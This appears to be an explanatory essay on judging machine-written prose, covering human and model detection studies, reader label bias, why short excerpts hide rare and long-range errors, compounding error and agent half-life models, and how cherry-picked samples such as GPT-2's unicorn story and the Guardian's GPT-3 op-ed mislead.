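Detection accuracy can even rise when a model's writing improves, which would make the improvement look like a step backwards. Clark and colleagues took their human stories from Reddit without selecting for quality, so a model that wrote much more polished stories might be easier to recognise. A model that only matches the Reddit stories may also fall well short of professional authors.

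Other tasks leave more room to show improvement. Clark and colleagues recommend RoFT, a game in which a passage begins with human sentences and may switch to machine-written ones. Players see one sentence at a time and try to identify the first machine-written one. In a ten-sentence passage, a random guess would be right about one time in ten, and a wrong answer still shows how far off the player was. Players beat chance but usually missed the exact sentence. Their skill varied widely, and some improved with practice. Researchers can compare models by how many machine-written sentences players read before noticing the switch, which is more informative than a yes-or-no judgment of the whole passage.

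In Scarecrow, Dou and colleagues' method for marking errors, readers assign each faulty stretch of text to one of ten types, rate how serious it is and explain what is wrong. They are not asked whether a person or a machine wrote it. The types include bad grammar, repetition, self-contradiction, departures from the prompt, wrong arithmetic, and claims that a reader would have to look up. The more than 41,000 marked stretches revealed measurable differences between human paragraphs and those GPT-3 produced under ordinary sampling, although readers in Clark and colleagues' experiment did no better than guessing at who wrote passages of similar length. Larger models made fewer common-sense errors but not fewer arithmetic errors, a difference that a single accuracy figure can't show. Error counts have a limit too, because readers also mark faults in human text, and GPT-3's best paragraphs had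 about as few.

### Readers who know the habits of AI prose

Machine text can still differ from human text even when most people score 50% at telling them apart. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or a machine. For each newspaper or magazine article, a language model wrote another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Four of the freelancers never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four labelled 57% of the articles by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human articles, which is little better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

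Five others often used language models for editing, copywriting or creative writing. They caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 95%. The researchers did not train them or tell them which answers were wrong.

The five then judged four more sets of 60 articles. These included text by a Claude model, text that GPT-4o had paraphrased, and text by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. For the last set, the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the readers used to spot machine text and told it to avoid them. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong once. Individual readers were less reliable. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and so missed 25 of the 30 articles o1-pro wrote without the guide and all 30 it wrote with the guide.

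Five readers are too few to show how common this skill is, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an earlier reader who had scored almost perfectly. All four also did well, which is good evidence that experience with AI writing matters. The AI text they read came from 2024 models, so their exact scores may not apply to current ones.

The clues they used were mostly habits of style:

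| Clue | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, such as *crucial* or *testament* | 53% |
| Sentence structure, such as lists of exactly three things | 36% |
| Grammar and punctuation, often too perfect | 25% |
| Lack of originality | 24% |
| Quotations that all sound alike | 22% |

One of the five readers noticed invented names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. The less experienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overused.

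These clues have little to do with whether an article is coherent. If a developer stopped a model from calling people Emily, its text would be harder to detect, but its plots and arguments would be no better. Practised readers would also still recognise a model that became much more coherent but kept overusing the same words. Their accuracy has not reached the 50% limit, but it mainly measures how distinctive a model's style is.

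### Language models as detectors

In Russell and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o with no guidance detected 71% of the AI articles overall, but only 7% of those that o1-pro had written to avoid the usual clues. By late 2026 the best models had caught up with specialised detection software.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and asked who had written its prose and who had thought of its ideas. The models could not search the web or see comparison texts. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on the question about prose rose quickly from one generation to the next:

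| Model | Year | Accuracy on prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 94% |

Most of Fable's remaining errors involved documents in which a model had written up or edited a person's ideas, partly because the researchers counted text as AI prose even if a model had edited it very lightly.

They also ran a larger test on about 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and academic writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, as did Pangram, the leading commercial detector. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Two of the researchers work for Pangram's maker and for Google, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI performed about as well. The documents came from public datasets, so some may have been in the models' training data. To check whether this affected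 the results, the researchers added 200 stories published by people or generated by models after the detectors' training ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on these than on the older fiction.

The documents averaged 751 words, about a page and a half, so the result is weak evidence of how well these models judge a single sentence.

Models can also explain their verdicts. They cited hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, themes and morals stated outright as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of a human writer. The division seen in 2019, when people noticed meaning and classifiers relied on word frequencies, is therefore less clear now. The explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but asking for them before the verdict made the verdicts more accurate.

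The strongest detectors could often also identify which company's model had written a text. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, identified the right company for 98% of new texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Machine prose in 2026 therefore still has identifying marks, though most human readers don't notice them. A text can have such marks and still be very well written, since human authors have recognisable styles too. For example, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a machine learning conference.

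### Detecting a text, liking it and judging its quality

Studies and headlines often conflate three separate questions: whether readers can tell that a machine wrote a story, whether they enjoy it, and whether it is as good as a human author's work.

An experiment at Villanova University, reported in the preprint *Bot or not*, measured the effect of a story's text separately from the effect of its author label. Each participant read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half of the participants that a human had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it. Participants rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones, but they also gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), ChatGPT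 stories labeled as human-written received the highest ratings.

The preprint reports 1,498 participants for this experiment. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), which names Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg as the researchers, gives 1,682 for the version in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Both samples are large, but the study used only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Adding readers makes the ratings of those six stories more precise, but it doesn't show how a different six would have compared. Time's headline, *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026), is therefore much broader than the experiment can support.

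In two further experiments, 905 people read a story of each kind and guessed which was which. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. A score of 40% is no better than chance, but readers may not have been guessing at random. If they preferred the ChatGPT story and assumed that the better story was human, they would be wrong more often than right. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who knew a lot about fiction did not, which fits Russell and colleagues' finding about frequent users.

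Other experiments have also found that the label affects ratings. PsyPost describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in which people rated creative writing lower when they thought AI had produced it. The researchers varied the style, the emotional tone and whether the characters were human. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the bias persisted when researchers tried to reduce it. Studies in which readers know or suspect that AI wrote a text will therefore tend to understate how much they like the text itself.

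People's stated opinion of a story may also differ from how much money or time they will spend on it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they were willing to pay as much and work as long to read the ending as those who saw the human label.

Quality is harder to assess than detection or preference. Ratings from general readers are evidence of quality, but they are also higher for stories that are short, clear and easy to enjoy. In Xie and colleagues' study, for instance, raters compared GPT-3's short stories with human ones that had been cut off. Error marking tests whether a text avoids faults, which is only part of good writing. Judgments by experienced editors or critics who don't know who wrote each text would add evidence that neither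 method provides.

A 2026 dispute shows how easily people can end up asking who or what wrote a text instead of how good it is. Desai and colleagues recount that people accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, was ridiculed for asking Claude whether a machine had written it. An inquiry cleared the author of misconduct. A true accusation would have changed who deserved credit for the story, but not the text the judges admired.

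## Which weaknesses can a short excerpt never show?

Most of the detection experiments used passages no longer than a page or two. A reader may miss a rare weakness in one short excerpt but will find it by checking enough of them. More excerpts of the same length will not reveal weaknesses in how distant parts of a text fit together.

### Rare lapses

Suppose that a model makes visible lapses, such as a senseless word or an impossible event, at a constant rate of r per word, and that each lapse is independent of the others. The probability that a passage of n words contains none is then

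P(clean) = exp(−rn)

This is an illustration, not a measurement of any real model. The table compares a model that makes one lapse per 500 words with one that makes one per 5,000:

| Length of passage | Clean, one lapse per 500 words | Clean, one lapse per 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 82% | 98% |
| 500 words | 37% | 90% |
| 2,000 words | 2% | 67% |
| 10,000 words | Almost never | 14% |

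One model is ten times as reliable as the other, but most 100-word excerpts from either contain no errors. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework that simulates literary worlds scene by scene, instructs judges in its scoring guide not to treat the absence of errors in a very short simulation as strong evidence of capability.

For lapses of this kind, though, the reader needs more text rather than longer passages. Twenty random 100-word excerpts total 2,000 words. The chance that all twenty are clean is about 2% for the weaker model (0.82 to the twentieth power) and 67% for the stronger one, the same as for a single 2,000-word passage. If lapses are independent, a reader can estimate their rate as well from many short excerpts as from a few long ones.

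The excerpts do have to come from all parts of the text, because openings can be unusually good. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) measured how closely the chapters of generated books followed their plans. The average score dropped to 65.4% in Chapter 2 and then drifted downwards, with later chapters scoring as low as 37.2%. The initial drop was partly because the system planned Chapter 1 directly from the plan for the whole book and planned the other chapters only after writing Chapter 1. But anyone who judged these books by their first chapters would have overrated them.

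### Errors that need distant passages

Suppose a 9,000-word story states at word 2,000 that Marta's husband drowned in April, and at word 4,700 that he drowned in October. Each sentence is flawless and fits its surroundings. A reader who judged the story as 18 separate 500-word excerpts could read every word without finding the contradiction. The 2,700-word gap is realistic, since Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, found that contradictory dates were, on average, about 30% of a story's length apart.

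Longer excerpts help only once they exceed the gap between the two dates, and then only gradually. A 3,000-word excerpt from this story can start anywhere in the first 6,000 words, but it contains both dates only if it starts between words 1,700 and 2,000. A randomly placed excerpt of that length has a 5% chance of containing both. The chance rises to 40% for 4,500 words and 67% for 6,000 words.

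Short excerpts can give a good estimate of local errors, which a reader can see in a sentence or a few neighbouring ones, but miss all the long-distance errors, which depend on text somewhere else. Clumsy grammar and repeated phrases are local errors, while contradicted dates and forgotten characters are usually long-distance ones.

A reader may need the whole text to notice an omission. If a character hides a key in the second scene, the reader has to reach the end to know that nobody ever uses it. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such setups with *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. One of Sir Henry's boots disappears early on, and the reader learns only much later that the thief wanted to train a hound to follow Sir Henry's scent.

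The researchers took human-written summaries of books, cut them off just before a setup of this kind led to its outcome, and had models write the continuation. A model judge gave 1 point if the continuation implied the real outcome, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted it. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.57 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.66. Many continuations were plausible but ignored the setup. The researchers' own method raised the averages to 0.91 and 0.94, but this is unsurprising because the method puts the required outcome into the prompt. A neutral score doesn't always indicate a fault, because a good writer might delay the outcome or choose a different one.

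Some contradictions appear only when three passages are compared. Suppose Chapter 1 makes Marta older than her sister Ines, Chapter 4 makes Ines older than their cousin Tom, and Chapter 9 makes Tom older than Marta. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes the same problem in claims gathered from several documents, which can pass every individual and pairwise check and still be jointly inconsistent. A story of 500 sentences has 124,750 pairs of sentences but about 20.7 million groups of three, so checking every combination is impractical.

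A judge can still concentrate on a short stretch of a story if it has the earlier text, which an excerpt leaves out. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, a model judge received stories of up to 100,000 words and reported a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages fell in roughly the last 10,000. The judge had a manageable amount to search and could still compare it with everything before it.

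### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Short tests can also hide how much a model has improved. Suppose that a task consists of H steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

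p^H = s

H × ln p = ln s

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50% and p close to 1, the achievable length is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can finish ten times as long, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short benchmarks can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of the tasks that models can finish grows quickly. The two models in the first table follow the same rule. One produces clean passages half the time at about 350 words, and the other does so at about 3,500. In 100-word excerpts, this tenfold difference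 shows up only as 82% clean against 98%.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues stated both assumptions, then tested models by giving them a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the models did worse than the formula predicts from their accuracy on the first turn.

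Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and found that reasoning before answering made a very large difference. Large models that answered directly could add no more than six, while GPT-5, which reasons first, could add 2,176. Adding numbers is much simpler than writing a story, and the researchers consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for longer practical work.

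### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-rate idea to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The data came from the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by the time a human needs for it. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time explained the agents' results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

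P(success) = 0.5^(t / T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a half-life of 59 minutes, the predicted length for 80% success is 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

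Ord's suggested explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that agents rarely recover from a failure in any of them. Human results did not fit as well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so at a constant rate they would succeed less than 1% of the time at 12 hours. They were still above 20%. (Ord's text gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, which is actually the figure for 6 hours.)

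In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. The title of the new post was *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment after having got that far. A reanalysis of METR's data had added an exponent, k, to the formula:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, an agent has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its half-life, compared with 25% at k = 1. For a task half as long as its half-life, the chance is 63%, compared with 71%. The original model therefore underestimated success on long tasks and overestimated it on short ones.

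However, the failure rate across many tasks can fall even if the agent does not become more reliable as it works. Suppose that half of a model's stories average one lapse per 500 words, half average one per 5,000, and neither rate ever changes. At the start, the average rate across all stories is about one lapse per 900 words. By word 2,000, nearly all the error-prone stories have had a lapse, so 97% of the stories that are still clean are the reliable kind, and the average rate for the clean stories is about one lapse per 4,000 words.

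Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that if tasks differ in difficulty, the kind of curve fitted to METR's data is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task, so a better fit to the same curve cannot determine which of these is happening.

Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. It attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. Three more experiments, including one with a different model, found the same effect. For Qwen3-8B, most of the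 drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt rather than from the request for more steps.

The effect may be much larger or smaller for prose. But a complete 500-word story is weaker evidence of how well a model would write the first 500 words of a novel than it seems, because the model may write the novel's opening under harder conditions.

### Does the error rate stay constant in prose?

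Consistency errors grow roughly in proportion to story length, as they would at a constant average rate. But Li and colleagues found that the errors were not spread evenly. In two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about the next token. Stories with more factual errors also tended to have more characterisation errors, although the correlation was modest (0.30) and may partly reflect differences between the models that wrote them.

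Clustering makes short excerpts look better. If a model averages one lapse per 500 words but its lapses come in tight groups of five, there is only one group per 2,500 words. About 96% of 100-word excerpts are then clean, compared with 82% if the lapses fell at random. That is almost as many as for the model that makes a tenth as many lapses. Clustering is also a reason to prefer scattered excerpts to one long passage when estimating local errors, since a single passage may include a bad stretch or miss every one.

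Errors may cluster because mistakes lead to further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an entirely correct history, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors. Very large models handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

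Biographies gave a different result. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write about 183 people at various lengths and checked each factual statement against Wikipedia and, if necessary, a web search. The share of supported statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words.

Earlier errors explained little of this rise. An unsupported statement made the next one only slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no measurable effect on statements after that. The researchers also had the model continue from a falsified opening sentence, for instance one with a changed birth date. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of statements were supported, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. The length of the preceding text didn't matter either. A 200-word section about the person's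 career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words or more than 400.

The best explanation was that the model ran out of facts it knew well. When it wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life, the share of its statements that had support was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than when it split the same length between two parts. A short biography therefore overstates the model's accuracy, because the model can use its most reliable knowledge first. Statements in a biography depend less on one another than steps in a running total do, which may be why errors spread in the running-total experiment but not in the biography one. In fiction, some mistakes probably stay isolated, but others, such as giving a character the wrong parent, can affect every later scene that relies on that detail.

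Models can also repair mistakes, which the simple formulas rule out. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, the writing system lets the model replace a passage in an earlier chapter to fix a continuity error. A finished story may therefore contain fewer errors than the model made while writing it.

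Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject a single error rate altogether. If every token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens would be entirely correct 37% of the time and a text of 1,000 tokens almost never. They object that current models write texts of several pages that hold together, and cite an estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend meaningfully on distant context. They therefore use separate error rates for these k key tokens and for the rest of the n tokens:

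P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If 90 of a text's 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the rest have a 0.01% error rate, the whole text is correct about 37% of the time. That is about the same as for a 100-token text in which every token has a 1% error rate. Most of the risk comes from the key tokens, which a reader of a short excerpt often cannot check.

Arbuzov and colleagues go further and suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text and may eventually stop growing, which would make very long texts almost as reliable as moderately long ones. They have not measured this, and it seems doubtful for fiction, because new chapters usually add people, dates and promises that later chapters must be consistent with. Li and colleagues found that errors grew roughly in proportion to length in stories of up to about 10,000 words, which gives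 no sign of levelling off.

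## What can one good or bad sample prove about a model?

A passage can mislead readers because it is short and because somebody chose it from several outputs. Showing only the best output makes a model look more reliable than it is, and showing only the worst makes it look less capable than it is.

GPT-2's most famous text is a news story about English-speaking unicorns. A person wrote the opening, which Holtzman and colleagues later reused, and the model added nine paragraphs in which a biologist named Jorge Pérez finds the animals and speculates about their origin. The story keeps the same subject, scientist and newspaper tone to the end. Radford and colleagues labelled it a "cherry pick of 10 samples", so readers of their paper did not see the other nine. Even the chosen sample contradicts itself early on, when the unicorns are named after "their distinctive horn" but have four horns each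 in the next sentence.

### The best of ten

Suppose that a model writes a good text with probability p, that the attempts are independent, and that the person choosing can recognise a good one. The chance that n attempts include at least one good text is

P(at least one good) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of outputs that are good | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
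| 1 in 5 | 20% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 22% |

One good story out of ten attempts proves that GPT-2 could write such a story, but a model that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds one time in 20 could both have produced it. Showing only the best attempt can also reverse a comparison between models. If a model succeeds one time in 20 and we see the best of its ten attempts, it looks good 40% of the time. A model that succeeds one time in five but gets a single attempt looks good only 20% of the time.

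OpenAI printed the number of tries above each of the eight samples in its announcement:

| Subject of the opening | Tries |
|---|---|
| Nuclear material stolen from a train | 1 |
| GPT-2 itself | 1 |
| Legolas and Gimli fighting orcs | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| English-speaking unicorns | 10 |
| A speech by John F. Kennedy, revived as a robot | 25 |
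| A rant against recycling | 25 |

The eight samples took 70 tries in all. OpenAI said the number of tries depended on how familiar the topic was. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time. On technical or obscure subjects, it could do badly. The table fits this explanation only roughly, since complaints about recycling are not an obscure topic.

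A first try can also be a selected sample, because a developer can drop a whole prompt if the result is poor. OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" of this kind, but believed that the samples were "not too unrepresentative". It also pointed out that it had used only ordinary top-k sampling. The samples give this defence some support, because they include obvious faults that someone who wanted only flawless text would have left out. In the *Lord of the Rings* scene, for example, Gimli is among the first to charge, but later he had been "in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it".

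Unselected outputs are better evidence. Radford and colleagues also printed unselected continuations of randomly chosen web pages, with the smallest and largest GPT-2 models side by side. One page was a history of an American army company in the Civil War. The largest model's continuation kept to the subject and style for all 256 tokens, although it said a captain born in 1829 joined the army in 1836, at about age seven. The smallest model's continuation began with a soldier but switched partway through to a news report about Syria. These pairs show an improvement with size that can't be explained by selection, though there are only five pairs and each continuation is less than a page long.

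In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each of the four model sizes, with and without top-k sampling. Readers could then draw a random sample and count the failures instead of taking the company's word that its examples were typical.

Without such a collection, it is easy to compare unlike things. In September 2019 the programmer leogao2 (2019) posted an unedited continuation of the unicorn opening by the smallest GPT-2. It starts as a convincing news report, then gives three different accounts of how long the unicorns have lived in the valley: more than 100 years, thousands of years, and only since people brought them from elsewhere. It ends by discussing deaths from alcohol. Comparing it with the larger model's famous version can't show how much of the large gap in quality is due to size, because the famous version was the best of ten and the two used different decoding rules.

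### An essay made from eight drafts

In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" RMIT, a university in Melbourne, wrote in an explainer that readers might be astonished at how coherent and consistent in style the piece was.

According to the editors' note at the bottom of the piece, quoted in Mind Matters (2020), GPT-3 produced eight essays, each with a different argument. The editors took the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of them. They wrote that they could have run one essay in full but wanted to capture the model's range of styles. They also said the work was like editing a human op-ed and took less time than many human op-eds do.

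Mind Matters objected that the most impressive thing about the article was its coherent narrative, and that the editors had put that together. Diggit Magazine's *How an 'essay writing robot' is echoing the voice of its creators* called the headline's claim "simply false". Futurism reported that experts worried a respected newspaper was misleading the public about an overhyped technology, but also noted that individual paragraphs were often coherent. The *Guardian* itself printed a reply the same week, *A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3*.

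The critics were right about coherence, because combining the best parts of several drafts is far more likely to produce a good essay than choosing one whole draft. Suppose that an essay has ten paragraphs and that the model gets each one right half the time. All ten paragraphs will be good in about 0.1% of essays, and a set of eight essays will include at least one like that 0.8% of the time. But an editor who can fill each of the ten places from any of the eight drafts will find a good paragraph for every place 96% of the time. This calculation ignores whether the chosen paragraphs fit together, a problem that cutting and reordering can fix.

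The editors' comparison with human op-eds does not answer this objection, because editors who cut and rearrange human work rarely have eight complete drafts to choose from. The time the editors spent on the essay also matters little, since picking out good paragraphs can be quick. The essay is fair evidence that GPT-3 could write good paragraphs of argument in 2020, but almost no evidence that it could organise an essay. One of the eight drafts, printed uncut, would have been much more informative.

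### Why one failure proves less than one success

Critics of a model can make the opposite mistake and treat one bad output as proof that it can't do a task. A model's output depends on its training, the prompt and the decoding rule. A good result normally requires all three to be adequate, so it shows that the model has what the task needs. A bad result may be due to the prompt or the decoding rule, so it can't establish that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or ability.

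*GPT-3*, a July 2020 blog post about the model, argues that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The blogger ran four slightly different story prompts five times each to show that small changes in wording could make the output radically better or worse. The effect was especially strong in models without instruction training, where a careless opening could produce careless prose.

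Decoding can also hide an ability. A participant in an online discussion, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, pointed out that at temperature 0 the model keeps giving the same answer, so if that answer is wrong, a hundred repetitions will all be wrong. The same model might nearly always be right if it drew several answers at random and a program kept the one with the highest total probability. This differs from cherry-picking because the program chooses without access to the right answer, and anyone can run it again. In prose, Dou and colleagues found that adding one penalty to GPT-3's greedy decoding took it from the worst setting they tested to the best.

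A good sample can also mislead. If a question has two possible answers, a model that guesses will be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time. A user who keeps rewording the question until the right answer appears is supplying some of the knowledge. A coherent page can't arise by luck in this way, but the model may have memorised it, as Karpathy's model did with the software licence in its C samples.

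### Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (*MIT Technology Review*, August 2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis presented a set of GPT-3's failures and argued that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". They gave it the openings of short everyday scenes and let it continue. In one, the reader wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 proposed removing the door, then cutting it in half with a table saw. The sentences are fluent, but the plan does not get the table through.

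Marcus and Davis were open about how they had chosen their questions. They published every prompt with the settings and their verdict on each answer, and wrote that the tests were not a representative or systematic sample. They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded any that the game answered sensibly, without recording how many.

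That is the unicorn problem in reverse, except that readers know the unicorn story was one of ten, while nobody knows how many questions Marcus and Davis discarded. Suppose that a model answers 90% of questions correctly and that its errors are random. A tester who asks 1,000 questions and keeps only the failures will have about 100, which will make the model look hopeless. If the tester asks those questions again, the model will get about 90% of them right.

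When the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran the surviving questions on GPT-3 itself, it solved about half. Some of the earlier failures had evidently come from chance or from the game, which used a modified model and settings that players could not control. GPT-3 still failed the other half, and failing questions as simple as how to move a table is a fair reason to doubt its grasp of the physical world. But we can't tell from these failures how often it made such mistakes in ordinary use.

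When people got correct answers from the model by improving the prompt, Marcus and Davis replied that users can't know in advance which wording will work. An ability that appears under one wording and vanishes under another is therefore of limited use, and may not amount to understanding. The two sides were partly answering different questions. The best prompt matters for finding out what a model could do with skilled handling, but a failure on an ordinary prompt counts directly against the model for someone who will rely on it without checking.

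### When repeated failure becomes evidence

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, n failures in a row have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model fails 20 times in a row, its success rate is unlikely to be above 14%. After 100 failures in a row, it is unlikely to be above 3%. These limits apply only to the prompt and settings the tester used. At temperature 0, the outputs are nearly identical, so 100 failures provide little more evidence than one.

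To draw a conclusion about the model, the tester has to rule out the other explanations:

- **Wording.** The failure persists across several sensible prompts, including some with solved examples.
- **Decoding.** It persists at more than one temperature.
- **Format.** The model succeeds on an easier task posed in the same way. If it can get a chair through a doorway but never a wide table, it has evidently understood what kind of answer the prompt calls for.
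- **Choice of tasks.** The tester fixed the list before seeing any answers and reports all of them.

If a varied and honest search finds no prompt that works, it is reasonable to conclude that the model probably can't do the task, or can do it only with help that ordinary users won't provide. Somebody may still find a prompt that works, but if no amount of failure could count against a model, the claim that it has an ability would be impossible to test.

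### Why one story cannot reveal sameness

Some weaknesses don't show in any single text, even a long and fairly chosen one. For example, a model's stories may all be good but nearly identical.

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*. A man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. The researchers removed the ending and had GPT-4 write 100 new ones at temperature 1. None resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Each continues the scene sensibly, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect how much the endings repeat one another.

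To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues took openings from 50 Reddit writing prompts and 50 summaries of television episodes. For each, they compared the human version with stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta. They divided every story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each break, the model read the story so far and wrote 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checked whether the events of a later segment turned up in them. The score for a segment is

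score = weighted average of −log(p₁), −log(p₂), …

where pⱼ is the share of the 20 continuations that contain the event when the model has read only the first j segments. Events that the model invents from an early point count for more, because less of the plot has prepared the way for them. An event that occurs in half of the continuations contributes 0.7, and one that occurs in a single continuation out of 20 contributes 3.0. In one human story, residents of a building find notes under their doors reading "DUCK!", and the last door opens on a woman whose note reads "Goose." That twist scores 13.8, which appears to be the value for an event that none of the continuations contained.

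Human stories scored much higher than machine stories on both datasets, by more than 6 points against LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3 and GPT-4 also tended to produce the same events as each other. When the researchers compared LLaMA-3's stories with continuations by GPT-4, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories.

This shows that models seldom produce what people write. It doesn't necessarily show that people vary more, because the comparison texts all came from models. If every human author had used the same twist and no model had, each human story would still have scored as unique.

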